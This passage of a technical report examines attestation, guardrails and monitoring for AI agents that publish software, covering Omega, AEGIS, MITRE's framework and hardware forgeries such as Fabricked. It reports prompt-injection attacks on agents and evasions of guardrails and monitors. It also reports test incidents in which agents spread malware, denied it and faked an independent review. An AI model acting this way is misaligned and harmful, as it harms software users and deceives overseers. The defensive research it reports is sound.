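3. A user sends an input, x. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail and produces a response, r.
4. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r), and the platform signs m and d together with its attestation key.
5. The user receives r and the signed report.

The user then checks that the signature leads back to the platform's root certificate, that m matches the value computed from the published code of f, and that d matches the hash of the input they sent and the response they received. If all three checks pass, the published program produced this response to this input. Anyone can read that program and confirm it applies the guardrail before returning an answer.

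If the code has to stay private, an auditor could inspect it and publish their findings with the code's hash, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also describes. Users would then have to trust the auditor.

The same method could work for software packages. Suppose r is a package, and the guardrail refuses any package that adds an installation script. A registry that required this proof would have rejected Cline 2.3.0, because the intruder had a valid token but could not have obtained a proof for a package with an added installation script.

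### Tampering tests, speed and cost

Jin and colleagues built a prototype with OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, and ran it in an AWS Nitro Enclave, an isolated environment in Amazon's cloud. The agent could reach its language model, GPT-5.1, only through a local proxy that applied the guardrail.

The researchers then tampered with the system. When they changed a line of the guardrail's code, the measurement failed to match in all 10 attempts. Changing a random byte of the report made the signature invalid in all 100 attempts, and changing the response produced a hash mismatch in all 100. Hashes and signatures should catch every such change, so these results mainly confirm that the researchers implemented the checks correctly. The tests did not include an attack on the wrapper.

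Running in the enclave made responses and guardrail checks roughly 25 to 38% slower, though times varied widely between requests. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, took 547 milliseconds per check instead of 421. Loki, a tool that checks facts by searching the web, took 20.4 seconds instead of 16.0. Producing an attestation report added about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds.

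The enclave needed a machine that cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary server that could run OpenClaw. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, which matters for a hobbyist's chatbot but hardly for a company's release agent. Most of the difference comes from the enclave having to keep its whole operating system and all its software in memory.

### Why it is not a proof of safety

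A proof that the guardrail ran is only as useful as the guardrail is accurate, because a text that the guardrail misses can still come with a valid proof. In the researchers' tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe texts, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. Loki missed 19% of the false statements.

A dishonest developer can also evade the guardrail. The guardrail's code is public, so the developer can test different wordings in private until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a genuine proof with every answer. They therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

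A flaw in the wrapper would be more serious, because the unmeasured agent runs inside the same enclave. If the flaw let the agent run its own commands, the agent could bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement, which the platform records before the agent is loaded. In the prototype, a small server inside the enclave accepts text and obtains a signed report for it. An escaped agent could presumably send this server text that had not passed through the guardrail. The researchers suggest allowing developers to load only prompts, not executable code. This would make an escape harder but exclude agents that need their own programs.

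In the prototype's demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, reports cover only the hash of the response, Hash(r), and not the user's question, x. A developer could therefore take a signed "Yes, that is safe" from one conversation and present it in another. Including x in the report would prevent this if the question is distinctive, which a user can ensure by adding a random number as a nonce.

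Users must also trust AWS, whose hypervisor measures the wrapper and protects the attestation key. A developer with full control of the rented server's operating system (degree 3) cannot forge a report, but an attacker who controls the hypervisor (degree 4) might be able to.

### Omega's three privilege levels

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system meant to protect agents even from a hostile hypervisor. Omega runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine. Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would be simpler, but one took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's processors support only about 500 of them per server.

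Omega separates the agents from the software that supervises them by using an AMD processor feature that divides a confidential virtual machine into privilege levels. The processor keeps a table of which levels may use each page of memory.

| Level | Software | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | Trusted monitor | Measures software at start-up and sets the memory permissions of the levels below |
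| 1 | Platform and orchestrator | Starts agents, passes on their messages, enforces policies and keeps logs |
| 2 | Agents and the language model service | Carries out tasks, without direct access to the network |

An agent at level 2 cannot read or change the orchestrator's memory, and it must send the orchestrator a request to use any outside tool. All agents share level 2, so the platform also gives each one a separate address space.

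The language model runs on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor in confidential mode, and Omega encrypts the data travelling between the two processors. This prevents a hostile operator from changing the model's input in transit, which is what the attacker did in the "signature valid" example.

### Differential attestation

A user who wants to verify an answer from Omega needs to know which platform, model and agent produced it. In the researchers' tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, or 25.5 seconds in total. These parts rarely change between requests, so to avoid repeating that delay, Omega measures them once and afterwards measures only what is new. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation.

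1. **Start-up.** AMD's security processor measures the trusted monitor. The firmware and the platform's kernel are then measured as they load, and start-up continues only if the results match approved values.
2. **Platform check.** The user sends a nonce. Omega returns a report signed by the AMD chip, which covers the nonce, a hash of the graphics processor's own attestation report and a hash of a temporary public key. Once the user has verified it, the two sides use that key to set up an encrypted connection.
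3. **First use of an agent.** Omega measures the agent's code, its model and its policy, and stores the results in protected memory.
4. **Each request.** The user sends an input x, a policy u and a new nonce n. When the agent has produced a result r, Omega hashes x, u and r and combines the hashes with the stored measurements.

The report for a request therefore contains roughly

(h_code, h_model, h_policy, H(x), H(u), H(r), n),

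where the first three values come from storage. Only the others are new, and measuring the input and output takes about 0.2 seconds.

The researchers checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. It proved that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega system with the required agent and model computed the result, and no attacker learned the request or the result. The proof assumes that the chips' own attestation works, and it covers the protocol's design but not the code that implements it.

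Reusing measurements also widens the gap between check and use, because a stored hash may date from long before the request.

### What Omega assumes

Omega's threat model includes an attacker who controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system, its device drivers, the network, the storage and the scheduler. This attacker can read or alter any unprotected memory, delay agents, forge or replay messages and exploit weaknesses in the language model.

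The threat model excludes physical attacks, denial of service and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as the time a computation takes. It also assumes that the confidential-computing hardware works correctly. Attacks such as Fabricked, BadFuse and TEE.fail break that assumption.

Omega treats outside models, tools and other agents as untrusted until it has measured and authenticated them. After that, it assumes each component behaves according to its measurement and does not defend against the component being compromised later.

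This last assumption is weaker than it may sound, because a hijacked agent can still match its measurement, as in the example of the supplier's poisoned document. An agent that already had a back door when it was measured can match too, since, as Forough and colleagues note, software tampered with before measurement will attest correctly. If a company had built an agent with the malicious agent-framework release and approved the resulting hash, Omega would have started it as usual. The malware could still have collected passwords within its reach, but it could have sent them out only through a tool call that the policy allowed.

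### Policy enforced outside the agent

Omega checks the agent's actions in the orchestrator, where the agent cannot alter or skip the check. Whenever an agent calls a tool or sends a message to another agent, the orchestrator compares the request with the policy and either forwards the request or returns an error. It does not apply the policy to the agent's calls to the language model, because a bad plan does no harm until the agent acts on it.

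A simplified rule for a release agent might be:

allow_publish :- functionIs("publish") ∧ eq(argVal("package"), "payroll-lib") ∧ le(numCalls("publish"), 1) ∧ userAllows("publish")

The rule lets the agent publish only the package payroll-lib, at most once, and only after a person approves. Hidden text in a bug report cannot change the rule, even if it changes what the model tries to do.

To test the policies, Bodea and colleagues adapted MCPSecBench, a collection of attacks on agents that use tools. They wrote their own attacks in five categories and ran each with 20 user prompts, ten times over, using OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B.

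| Attack | Example | Success without policy | Success with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | E-mail the user's secret keys to a stranger | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeated action | Buy two guitars instead of one | 90% | 0% |
| Forbidden file | Read a file that the agent's instructions prohibit | 100% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Reveal the user's login details | 99.5% | 0% |
| Altered action | Add 1,000 dollars to a 125-dollar transfer | 100% | 0%, with user confirmation |

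The researchers knew each attack when they wrote the policy against it. The zeros therefore show that the orchestrator enforces its rules, not that an administrator would think of the right rules before an attack. In the last row, the result also depends on the user noticing the wrong amount. The tested model is much older than the best models of late 2026, which may resist more of these attacks on their own. However, a rule against e-mailing strangers works the same way with any model.

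Blocking an attack did not always get the agent back to its task. Without an attack, GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of the prompts. That share fell to 71% under attack and recovered only to 81% with the policy on. For a much smaller DeepSeek model, the figures were 76%, 18% and 27%. A policy might therefore stop a hijacked agent from publishing a malicious release but still leave the company without the security fix it asked for.

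### Performance, and what the prototype lacked

Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a call to the model. Omega started an agent in about a tenth of a second, 181 times as fast as starting a separate confidential virtual machine, and used less than a tenth of the memory. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, each step was 5 to 20% faster than with separate confidential virtual machines, but on average 36% slower than with ordinary containers, which offer no protection from the cloud operator. These comparisons leave out the time Omega spends measuring software.

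The prototype also lacked the privilege levels meant to keep an agent from breaking into the orchestrator, and the researchers evaluated it without the measured start-up. They estimated the missing slowdown separately. Switching between levels takes about 0.01 milliseconds, so they expect it to slow a task by at most 0.03%. That is a reasonable estimate of speed, but it doesn't show how well the separation would hold, and nobody tested whether an agent running hostile code could break into the orchestrator.

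Forough and colleagues compare seven systems against nine threats and credit only Omega with at least partial protection against all nine. The comparison is more about Omega's design than its prototype.

A stricter design puts the supervisor in a separate confidential virtual machine, so that an agent that takes over its own machine still doesn't control the supervisor. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) implements this design for Arm processors. The agent gets only fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in approved requests.

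### Releasing a key only to attested code

Attestation can also decide who gets a secret. A company can store its release-signing key in encrypted form with a cloud provider and have the provider decrypt it only for approved software. With AWS, the process would be:

1. The enclave creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report.
2. It sends the report and the encrypted signing key to AWS's key management service.
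3. The service compares the enclave's measurement with the approved value in the company's key policy.
4. If they match, the service decrypts the signing key and, as AWS explains, encrypts the reply with the enclave's temporary public key.

Only the enclave can read the reply. Someone with nothing but a stolen credential, like the Cline intruder, would not get the key.

According to AWS's documentation, the condition on an enclave's image covers decryption and four operations that generate or derive keys or random numbers, but not signing. The company therefore cannot use this condition to have AWS keep the private key and sign only for the approved enclave. It has to let the enclave decrypt the key and sign with it.

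Microsoft's cloud can also release a key after attestation. The sample policy in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* requires an AMD confidential virtual machine that complies with Azure's rules. Any such machine could receive the key under those conditions alone, so a company would also need to specify which software may receive it.

The damage an attacker can do depends on which program inside the protected area holds the signing key. If the agent process holds it, an attacker who runs code in that process (degree 2) can copy the key and sign malicious releases elsewhere for as long as people trust that key. If the orchestrator holds it, the agent can only request signatures, but the orchestrator may still sign a malicious package at the agent's request.

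### One release, two attackers

Suppose a company runs its release agent in a complete version of Omega, in which the privilege levels work. The company has added a signing service to the orchestrator, which receives the signing key only after attestation. The agent has built version 2.5.0 of payroll-lib and asks to publish it. The policy allows one release of that package per task without human approval. Customers' installers accept only packages signed with the company's key.

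In one case, the attacker controls the host, including the hypervisor, but has not hijacked the agent. In the other, a bug report has hijacked an agent on an uncompromised host and led it to add a line of code that sends passwords to a stranger.

| Layer | Hostile host, honest agent | Honest host, hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory protection | Stops the host from reading the key or secretly changing the package | Does not help, because the agent changes its own files |
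| Attestation and key release | Deny the key to an altered orchestrator | Pass, because all the software is approved |
| Privilege levels | Not relevant, because the host is outside the virtual machine | Stop the agent from reading the key or editing the policy |
| Policy | Stays in force, because the host cannot change it | Blocks other packages and a second release, but allows this one |
| Signature on the package | Exposes a package that the host swaps on its way out | Is valid, although the package is malicious |

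The host can still choose what data to send into the protected machine and what to withhold. If the agent fetches its source code through the host without checking a signature or hash, the host can supply altered code. The protected machine would then build and sign the wrong program, even though its hardware has no fault. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a real flaw of this kind in a sample program for Intel's enclaves. The program trusted a memory address supplied by the host, so the host could forge a session and choose the key that encrypted the user's data.

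The company can prevent such a substitution by having the orchestrator check that a maintainer signed the exact source version. The orchestrator could also refuse any source version older than the last one it published, to keep the host from supplying old signed code. Omega similarly protects an agent's stored memory with a counter that only goes up, so an older copy has the wrong number. Neither measure can force the host to deliver a release, so a hostile operator could still hold back an urgent security fix.

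The hijacked agent has an easier task, since it only has to make a permitted request. It asks for a signature on the malicious package x′, and the orchestrator computes σ = Sign(sk, x′). The private key never leaves protected memory, and the differential attestation report correctly records the approved model, code and policy along with the result. Customers' installers accept x′ because its signature is valid.

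### Approving the package before the agent reads anything

Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, measured how often this kind of misuse succeeds. They gave agents access to a keystore, a device that signs files without revealing its private key, though most tests used a software stand-in. They used hidden instructions to try to make the agents sign the wrong file. With no protection apart from the keystore, the attacks produced an unauthorised signature in 18 of 108 attempts across three models. The researchers had told the models to follow all instructions and left out a fourth model that almost never obeyed the attacker, so the rate is weak evidence about other agents. But the result confirms that protecting a key from theft does not prevent its misuse.

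Their remedy is for the operator to register the file's hash, h = H(x), before the agent reads any outside text, through a channel that the agent cannot use. When the agent later requests a signature on a file y, the software in front of the keystore refuses the request unless H(y) = h. With this check, none of the 108 attempts succeeded. The result does not depend on the model, because even a completely hijacked agent cannot feasibly find a different file with the same hash.

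A company could add the same rule to Omega, whose policies let users fill in values for each task. The orchestrator itself would have to hash the package, since a hijacked agent could report the approved hash and hand over a different file.

This works well if the company has already reviewed the package and the agent only needs to publish it. If the agent also writes the fix, there is nothing to hash beforehand. The company could have one agent write the fix and a reviewer approve the finished package. A separate publishing task would then start with the approved hash.

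When no hash was registered, Sambrook and Sovio's system asked a person to approve each signature. These requests also stopped every attack in their tests, but only because nobody answered and the requests timed out, so the tests do not show how often a busy reviewer would approve a malicious file.

The researchers also tried a language model as a reviewer. They gave it the user's request and details such as the file's name and size, but not the file's contents. When the user had asked for a signature on "contract.txt" and the attacker substituted an unrelated file called "appendix_b.txt", the reviewer stopped every attack. When the attacker renamed the file "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", it stopped none in 60 trials. A malicious package called payroll-lib 2.5.0 would have exactly the expected name.

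## Attesting what an agent does: unmodified agents that spread malware, and the AEGIS experiment

An outsider was behind every real malicious update described so far. But in two security tests that came to light in the summer of 2026, agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to spread malware through real software channels without any outside attacker. Nobody had hijacked them or altered their code, so both agents would have passed remote attestation.

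### A malicious pull request during a UK government test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it asked agents to break into simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

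AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block help with attacks, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs it supplied the wrong task prompt by mistake, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. In *Incident Report*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under such conditions.

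In the most serious run, the agent noticed that a real developer's e-mail address used a domain it had seen in its test machine's network records. SC Media (2026) reports that the agent wrongly concluded it could reach its target by infecting the developer's open-source project, myNetwork. It opened a pull request containing a program that would install malware. It also hid an instruction for the developer's coding agent in an issue on another project, and sent e-mails with malicious downloads.

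Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer about the pull request. The agent altered the code to look harmless and denied everything. It then used a second account to post a favourable review, presented as independent and timed to appear a few minutes after the denial. Demir began to doubt himself, but ran the original code in an isolated environment and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request.

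AISI noticed the activity only because its general security monitoring flagged traffic to Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then the pull request was public, and AISI concedes that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

### A malicious package that ran on 15 real systems

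The other agent succeeded in publishing malware. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a secret. According to its prompt, the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at the company that ran the test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic had left out the classifiers and monitoring it uses in its public products, though the model did have its usual safety training.

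During the exercise, the agent found a document telling new employees to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It decided to publish malware under that name and wait for the fictional company to install it. It needed an e-mail address to register on PyPI, but most e-mail providers required a phone number. The agent tried and failed to get money for a phone number, and eventually found a free e-mail service that PyPI accepted.

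PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had installed and run it. Anthropic (2026) later concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to look for malware. One company's scanner leaked credentials, which the agent used to get into that company's live database. The agent was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old test records in July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident.

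Anthropic at first attributed the attack mainly to the agent's false belief that it was in a simulation, but the later assessment is harsher. Researchers replayed the session from just before the agent committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. In 88% of replays, up from about 11%, the agent acknowledged that its target might be real, but it attacked about as often as before. It abandoned its original route every time only when told unambiguously that the host was on the public internet.

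Reminding the agent which systems it was allowed to touch worked 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time after the agent had taken three more steps. A sentence in the system prompt is therefore weak protection for an agent that works for hours.

Both agents had instructions to attack something, so neither incident is good evidence of how often an ordinary release agent would behave this way. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in everyday use.

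### Why a report on the code would have been correct

No attacker had any control over these agents. Each ran the model, program and settings that its testers had installed, and an attestation report would have confirmed this. If the report had covered the safety filters, it would have correctly listed them as switched off.

A broader report could have exposed the testers' mistakes. A hash of the task prompt would have revealed AISI's mix-up, provided the verifier knew which prompt belonged to which challenge. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs with the right instructions. A check of the network settings could have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's test, even though that fault lay in the agent's surroundings and not in the agent.

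Signatures and provenance would not have helped much against the PyPI package either. The agent had registered the account, so its uploads were authorized, and there were no earlier versions for an installer to compare the package's provenance with. A one-day waiting period like pnpm's would have protected ordinary users, since the package was online for only an hour.

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the attack. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught it reliably. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning afterwards missed it, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. A safer monitor would look at what the agent does and give little weight to its explanations.

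### How AEGIS records an agent's actions

Li and colleagues built AEGIS to catch hijacked agents. It signs a record of an agent's actions and compares that record with the limits of the agent's task, a method they call behavioural attestation. They designed it for computing clusters that many researchers share, where an agent usually has all the access rights of the person who started it.

1. **Limits.** Before the agent starts, its user specifies which files, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may send. The user can also start from a template or have a language model draft the limits from the task description. AEGIS signs the limits and ties them to the job's number, so that nobody can substitute looser ones.
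2. **Recording.** A small program in the operating system's kernel records which files the agent opens, how much it reads and writes, which addresses it contacts and which programs it starts.
3. **Signing.** Once a second, a collector on the same machine signs the new records and sends them to a central verifier.
4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the records against the limits.
5. **Response.** Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, cuts off its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends the job and revokes its credentials.

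In simplified form, if E_t is the set of actions recorded in second t, A the set of permitted actions, b_i the number of bytes sent in second i and B the limit on data sent, the verifier requires

e ∈ A for every e in E_t, and b₁ + b₂ + … + b_t ≤ B.

The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards, it raises an alert, because the two may be smuggling data out together. This check would have missed the agents in AISI's test, because one of them left messages and account details on GitHub, outside AISI's systems, and later agents found and used them.

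### Four attacks and 42 harmless actions

Li and colleagues ran four kinds of attack against AEGIS on a real machine, three times each. AEGIS detected all 12.

| Attack | Source of the hidden instruction or leak | Median time to detection | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | A poisoned data file | 500.27 ms | 68 bytes |
| Shared machine | Text that another user's job left in a temporary folder | 500.13 ms | 50 bytes |
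| Compromised tool | The output of a tool the agent used | 500.19 ms | 519 bytes |
| Cooperating agents | One agent stored data for another to send out | 500.19 ms | 503 bytes |

The times are so similar because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second recording period. Detection took about 50 milliseconds with a 100-millisecond period and 5 seconds with a 10-second period. The 500-millisecond result therefore reflects the reporting schedule more than the difficulty of recognising an attack. An action at the start of a one-second period would go unchecked for about a second.

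Even these small amounts of data are enough to contain a 256-bit signing key, which is only 32 bytes long. An agent with access to such a key could have sent it out before AEGIS reacted in any of the four attacks.

In a separate controlled test, the researchers switched off parts of the verifier. One part was the injection signatures, a list of known phrases and patterns that attackers use. Without them, AEGIS detected three of the four attacks and missed the compromised tool, the attack most like a malicious update. These signatures are off by default, and Li and colleagues point out that attackers can evade pattern matching by disguising their text. Removing any one of three other checks, such as the one for sensitive files, also let one attack through. With only basic limits on file locations, AEGIS detected none of the four attacks.

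Its verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time at the one-second setting. Recording added more overhead, slowing file reads by up to 28% in a test that only read files. Normal work should slow down much less.

AEGIS also raised no alerts during six ordinary workflows with 42 harmless actions. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Even if the 42 actions were a random sample of an agent's work, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% of actions (at 95% confidence), or about 70 false alarms a day for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day.

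The 12 detections are weaker evidence than 12 separate attacks would be, because they came from four attacks run three times each, and repeating an attack mostly shows that the software is consistent. Four attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the researchers chose both the attacks and the limits. The experiment does show that the recording works on real hardware, and that AEGIS can recognise an action within about a second if someone has forbidden it in advance.

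### From detection to approval before the action

A one-second recording period is too long to prevent a malicious software release. Suppose a hijacked release agent starts uploading a malicious package 200 milliseconds into the period and finishes at 700 milliseconds. The collector signs its records at 1,000 milliseconds. Even if the verifier spots a violation at once and ends the job, the package is already in the registry, and stopping the agent does not withdraw it. Stopping the agent also does not withdraw a command to erase laptops that it has already sent.

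A shorter recording period would catch some slow uploads in progress, but it could not guarantee that the check finishes before the upload does. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS does not prevent the first harmful step, and suggest that some resources may need stricter controls that act immediately.

Early detection can still help if the attack takes a long time. In the PyPI incident, the agent reached the internet at about its 30th action but did not publish the package until about its 1,400th. If AEGIS had been running with limits that allowed only the exercise's own addresses, it could have stopped the agent long before publication. At AISI the limits would have been harder to write, because the agents needed the internet to download tools. If the limits had allowed GitHub, AEGIS would have recorded the connection, but could not have determined from the encrypted traffic whether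 the agent was downloading a tool or submitting malware.

A release agent hijacked by a poisoned document poses the same problem, because it can add a back door and publish the package without exceeding its limits.

An update service therefore needs to withhold the release until two separate checks have passed:

1. The service receives the package, computes its hash and keeps the package from users.
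2. It asks the verifier for signed records of everything the agent has done up to that moment. If any records are missing or show a violation, it refuses the release.
3. A reviewer examines the package and approves its hash.
4. The service publishes only the package with that hash.

The records can show that an agent strayed from its task, for instance by reading a password file. The reviewer can also find a back door that a policy check like Omega's would miss because the agent broke no limit when adding it.

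The myNetwork case is a real example of requiring approval before an action. The malicious code could not enter the project until the maintainer accepted it, so Demir had time to examine it. The agent used a second account to try to fake a second opinion. An update service should accept approvals only from already known reviewers, and those reviewers should judge the code, not the discussion around it.

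### Checking the operating system while it runs

AEGIS assumes that the attacker starts without root access (full administrator rights on the machine) and that the kernel and the collector are trustworthy. An attacker at degree 3 could feed the collector false records, which the collector would sign. The verifier would then receive a false history of harmless actions with a valid signature.

A draft from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, addresses this gap. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the operating system repeatedly while it runs, by default every 60 seconds. The framework is for software inside trusted execution environments, and it adds evidence about the running system to the usual measurements of firmware and programs.

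Part of this evidence concerns the kernel. A checker hashes the system call table, the kernel's list of the functions that handle programs' requests, and compares the hash with the one from start-up. It also compares the kernel's loaded modules with an approved list. A more thorough checker examines the structure of kernel memory to find rootkits, malware that alters the kernel to hide itself. Other checks record which programs start and which addresses they contact, much as AEGIS does.

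The kernel checks matter most because the other records depend on them. *MITRE's New Continuous Remote Attestation Framework for the AI Era* (Rogers, 2026) explains that an attacker who has changed the kernel can edit what the system reports about itself.

The checker must also be out of the attacker's reach. The framework allows it to run at a higher privilege level than the operating system, as Omega's trusted monitor does. But the framework also allows it to run in a container beside the agent, and the simplest kernel checks use a recording tool that runs inside the kernel they examine. An attacker with root access could probably falsify the results of such a check, so only running the checker at the higher privilege level closes AEGIS's gap.

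Some changes would escape the basic checks in any arrangement. Linux has tracing features that let an administrator attach extra code to kernel functions, and an attacker could use them to redirect the kernel without altering the system call table or the list of modules. Spina and colleagues advise thorough implementations to list these attachments too, and require those that don't to disclose the gap. They also warn that file measurements may miss scripts that a program loads or generates while running, as AI software often does. Prompt injection is outside the framework's scope.

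### What happens between two checks

The framework recommends releasing a machine's keys only after it passes attestation, and revoking them if it later fails. A machine also fails if it doesn't report for two intervals (two minutes by default). Service credentials should last no longer than two to three intervals.

Two or three minutes is still long enough to publish a malicious release. The TanStack attacker published 84 package versions in about six minutes. On-demand attestation, which lets an outside service request an immediate check, is more useful for releases. An update service could require a new check before accepting each package, in addition to reviewing the package itself.

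No experiment has yet shown that the framework works as a whole. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) leaves testing its defences on a working implementation to future work. Neither document gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or measured overhead, so even AEGIS's small experiment is stronger evidence on those points.

Most of the support comes from people close to the project. Rogers heads Invary, which sells kernel checks of this kind and helped write the framework. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that a clever attacker can mislead a verifier whose evidence covers only a few components. Their argument is sound, but three of them also co-wrote the framework.

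MITRE assumes that the hardware works as specified and that nobody has compromised the attestation keys. It acknowledges that the framework cannot detect forged measurements if an attacker has compromised the chip.

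## Forged attestation: Fabricked, BadFuse and TEE.fail

Omega and MITRE's framework both rely on the processor to measure software correctly and keep its attestation key secret. Three attacks published between October 2025 and May 2026 showed that AMD and Intel server processors can fail to do this. Fabricked made an AMD chip sign a false measurement. BadFuse and TEE.fail extracted the secrets that the signatures depend on, so an attacker could forge attestation reports without the chip.

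### What a forger can claim

Suppose an update service accepts releases only from a machine with the approved measurement m. The service sends a nonce, n, and the machine replies with a report that also covers its connection key, k:

σ = Sign(ak, m || n || H(k)),

where ak is the attestation key. An attacker who holds ak (degree 5) can fill in the approved m, the nonce that has just arrived and a hash of their own connection key. Every check then passes, even if the attacker's computer has no protected hardware at all. Asking for fresh reports more often does not help, because the forger can sign those too.

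An attacker at degree 4, who controls the hypervisor and firmware, should not be able to forge an attestation report. The hypervisor carries messages between a confidential virtual machine and the chip's security processor, but it doesn't have ak, the key that signs the reports. Fabricked gets around this by changing what the chip signs. This forgery works only on a machine the attacker controls, whereas someone with a copy of ak can forge reports anywhere until verifiers stop accepting the key.

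Even one forged attestation report can do lasting damage. If a company's key service sends its release-signing key to any machine that passes attestation, an attacker who forges one report gets the key and keeps it, even if the company fixes the attestation flaw the next day.

### Fabricked: a genuine signature on a false measurement

AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips. A network called Infinity Fabric carries data between them and the memory, and the motherboard's firmware sets up part of the routing when the machine starts. AMD does not trust this firmware, so the security processor is supposed to check the routing before it switches on protection for confidential virtual machines.

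Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found a gap in that check (*FABRICKED*, 2026). The security processor did not verify that the firmware had locked the routing settings, so a malicious host could change them while the processor was writing a table that records who may use each page of memory. The altered routing discarded these writes, but the processor continued as if they had succeeded. The table kept the contents the attacker had given it, and the attacker could keep changing it afterwards.

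The ETH Zurich researchers used this in two ways. In one, they started a modified virtual machine and replaced its stored measurement with that of an approved one. The chip then signed the false measurement with its genuine key every time.

A second attack switched on a debugging mode in a virtual machine that had legitimately passed attestation, letting the host read and change all its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the virtual machine could not detect the failures. Over 1,006 runs, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. A verifier that checked before the attack would have received a correct report that debugging was off. A host could use this method to copy a release-signing key or alter a package just before an agent signs it.

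Neither method requires physical access. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware, which a cloud operator has.

Schlüter and colleagues tested only one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation, because they had no suitable motherboard for older ones. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) also describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products, but it lists fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which include older generations, so those were probably affected too. It is unknown whether Intel's equivalent has a similar flaw, since Intel does not document its routing checks and the researchers could not test them.

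The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD released firmware for the main server processors between 26 November and 15 December and published its bulletin on 14 April 2026. The researchers point out that cloud providers have to hear about such flaws before their customers do, even though a provider may be the attacker.

A hostile provider also has no reason to install the fix. AMD therefore gives minimum firmware versions that a verifier can require, and a customer who doesn't raise the minimum will keep accepting reports from vulnerable machines. Customers may have to raise it again, because the ETH Zurich group has found another attack through Infinity Fabric. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde trick the security processor into writing values the attacker chooses.

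### Why old firmware cannot pass as new

Requiring a minimum firmware version protects the verifier only if an attacker cannot pass off old firmware as new. AMD's first confidential virtual machines did not prevent this. Each chip had one permanent attestation key, and the firmware version was just a field in the report. An attacker could install an old, vulnerable version, steal the key and sign a report that listed the latest version.

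The current design, SEV-SNP, gives each chip a different key for every firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how the chip derives these keys from a secret root seed. The root seed counts as version 255, the highest possible, and each lower version's seed is a hash of the one above:

seed(v − 1) = H(seed(v)).

When the machine starts, code built permanently into the chip computes this chain down to the version of the firmware it is about to load. This code passes on only what that version needs and blocks later software from reading the root seed.

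Suppose version 4 has a flaw that AMD fixes in version 5. An attacker who takes over version 4 can learn seed(4) and hash it to get seed(3), seed(2) and so on. But to get seed(5), they would have to find the input that H turned into seed(4), which is infeasible. The verifier gets a certificate from AMD for the specific chip and version, and a signature made with a version 4 key does not match the certificate for version 5. A verifier that requires version 5 is therefore safe from the flaw in version 4. In practice, AMD uses a separate chain like this for each of three layers of software.

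This also limits Fabricked. An attacker can keep a server on vulnerable firmware, but the server's reports will then carry the old version's signature.

### BadFuse: taking the root seed

The hash chain prevents someone who has the seed for an old version from computing the keys for newer ones. It doesn't protect against someone who has the root seed, seed(255), because every other seed can be computed from it. Hashing it 250 times gives seed(5), and 249 times gives seed(6). A forger with the root seed can therefore sign for any version, including those AMD has not released yet.

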